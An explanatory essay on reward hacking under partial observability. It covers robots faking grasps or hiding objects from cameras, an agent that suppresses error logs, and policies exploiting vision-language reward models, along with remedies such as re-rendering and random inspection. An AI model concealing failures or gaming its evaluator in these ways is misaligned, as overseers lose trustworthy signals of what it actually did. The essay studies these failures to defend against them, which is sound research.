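In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, trained a network to predict their preferences, and used its output as the reward. OpenAI's blog post about this work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the best-known example of an agent exploiting the camera's view. A robot that was meant to grasp an object instead held its hand in front of it, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

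Christiano and colleagues found that collecting human feedback throughout training stops the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works if people can see what is wrong in the clips they compare. If the camera angle misleads them, more comparisons only reinforce the error. The researchers also chose which clips to show by looking for disagreement among several reward networks, but networks trained on the same mistaken judgments will tend to agree.

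*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only part of what happens. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so the evaluator has to guess whether an empty log conceals a failure.

Suppose the evaluator gives 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and believes that an empty log hides an error with probability $p$. The agent then earns $1 - 2p$ on average for an empty log and −1 for a visible error. After a failed installation, the agent therefore earns more by hiding the error, unless the evaluator is certain that every empty log hides one.

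### Policies trained against vision-language models

More recent work replaces the human evaluator with a vision-language model. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using only a model's estimate of progress as the reward. When GPT-5 estimated progress, the robots reached a 50% success rate on only 7 tasks. On most of the others, estimated progress was high but true success was low.

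The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Hallucinated success was the main cause of 42% of the failures for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, though these percentages are not false-positive rates. The models took a blocked view of an object to mean that the robot had lifted it, for example, and the robots learned to arrange the objects or the camera to produce such errors.

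Sometimes the policy learns only to exploit the proxy. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), false positives raised the predicted reward during training, but the robot never completed the task. Errors can also occur when the footage is clear. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding an object above its target, but only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

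Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, provide the most careful measurements. Their robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They trained policies on the success probability from Robometer, the vision-language reward model from the kitchen experiments, and compared them with policies trained on the simulator's true outcome. They then ran some of the policies on a real robot:

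| Policy | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Before training, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer almost as high as success, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. It still separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved little and scored low. The average for all runs was 0.32. A designer who checked only the success rate would miss the problem with the wrong drawer and conclude that Robometer had worked.

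These averages explain why both outcomes became more common. If $p(c)$ is the frequency of outcome $c$ and $1/\beta$ is how strongly training favours reward, then at the start of training

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the runs it can replace. So early in training, an exploit can spread even if it scores no higher than real success. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring behaviour takes over, as in the shelf example. In a simpler version of the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures did displace successes.

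Luo and colleagues also report that, in 4,464 runs, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures, 73% of successes and 2% of other failures. The overall false-positive rate therefore depends on which kinds of failure the policy produces. Applying these rates to the failures in simulation gives a false-positive rate of 17% before training on Robometer and 32% after, so a rate measured before training can be far too low for the trained policy.

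*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks a more useful figure for language models, the share of accepted outcomes that are false. A rough equivalent on the real robot is the share of wrong-drawer failures among all successes and wrong-drawer failures. This share was 43% before training, 58% after training on Robometer, and 33% after training on the true outcome.

Robometer gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one. The drawers were in plain view, so Robometer misread its input rather than missing a hidden event. Training responds only to the reward, so wrong scores for a truly hidden event should affect the agent in the same way. A better model couldn't correct those scores, because the current observation doesn't show the event.

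### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to reward positive evidence instead of "cup not visible". The reward could require the camera to record the cup going into the box and the lid closing over it. The robot then gets nothing for hiding the cup behind the shelf, and it has a reason to keep its arm out of the camera's view. However, it also gets nothing if it puts the cup in the box and closes the lid while the view is blocked. It may also learn to fake the evidence, as the grasping robot did.

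*VLAW* (2026) counts a run as a success only if a vision-language judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives, but the judge's plain yes-or-no answers had already missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter threshold will tend to miss more. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) points out that a reward model also needs enough recall to give the policy something to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues saw this problem with their own reward model, which gives low scores when the view is unclear. The model was harder to exploit, and robots trained on it reached 50% success on 24 tasks, but on many of the tasks they failed, the reward was too weak to learn from.

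For "never" conditions, the designer can count unknown as failure, so that losing sight of the cup is scored the same as dropping it. The route behind the box then earns 0. But if something innocent has a 3% chance of blocking the view at each of 20 steps, 46% of runs without a drop fail too. Luo and colleagues tried a similarly strict rule, withholding the reward if any drawer other than the requested one moved by more than a millimetre. Before training, 88 of 512 runs succeeded, but 85 of those 88 broke this rule. After training with the rule, 25 of 512 succeeded.

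Rewarding the robot for looking is risky. If it earns a bonus of 0.05 each time it lifts the lid, it may open and close the box repeatedly to collect more reward. It's safer to give no bonus and withhold the final reward until the robot has looked and confirmed that the cup is inside. If looking takes three steps, the value of boxing the cup falls only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79, and the robot gains nothing by using the shelf.

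In a simulator, the designer can change the images that the detector scores. After each run, Luo and colleagues reset every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. The wrong drawer then appears untouched, so opening it earns little reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 16% of simulated runs and 11% of real ones, about as often as those trained on the true outcome. For the cup, the designer could render the scene without the shelf. This method requires a simulator during training, but no one has to label the runs.

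On a real robot, a person can inspect a random sample of runs. Suppose the robot can't tell which runs the person will inspect, and a hidden cup earns a penalty of $F$ instead of the reward of 1. Boxing the cup is then the better choice if the person inspects a fraction of at least $0.14/(1+F)$ of the runs. For the 5,040 runs in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs, that means:

| Reward if the person finds a hidden cup | Share of runs to inspect | Number of inspections |
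|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | about 700 |
| −1 | 7% | about 350 |
| −9 | 1.4% | about 70 |

Large penalties let a person check fewer runs, but the robot then learns more slowly. If the person checks 1.4% of runs, a robot that always hides the cup collects the full reward about 70 times on average before its first penalty, and by then the habit may be well established. To check a condition such as "never dropped", the person also has to watch the whole run, not just inspect the result.
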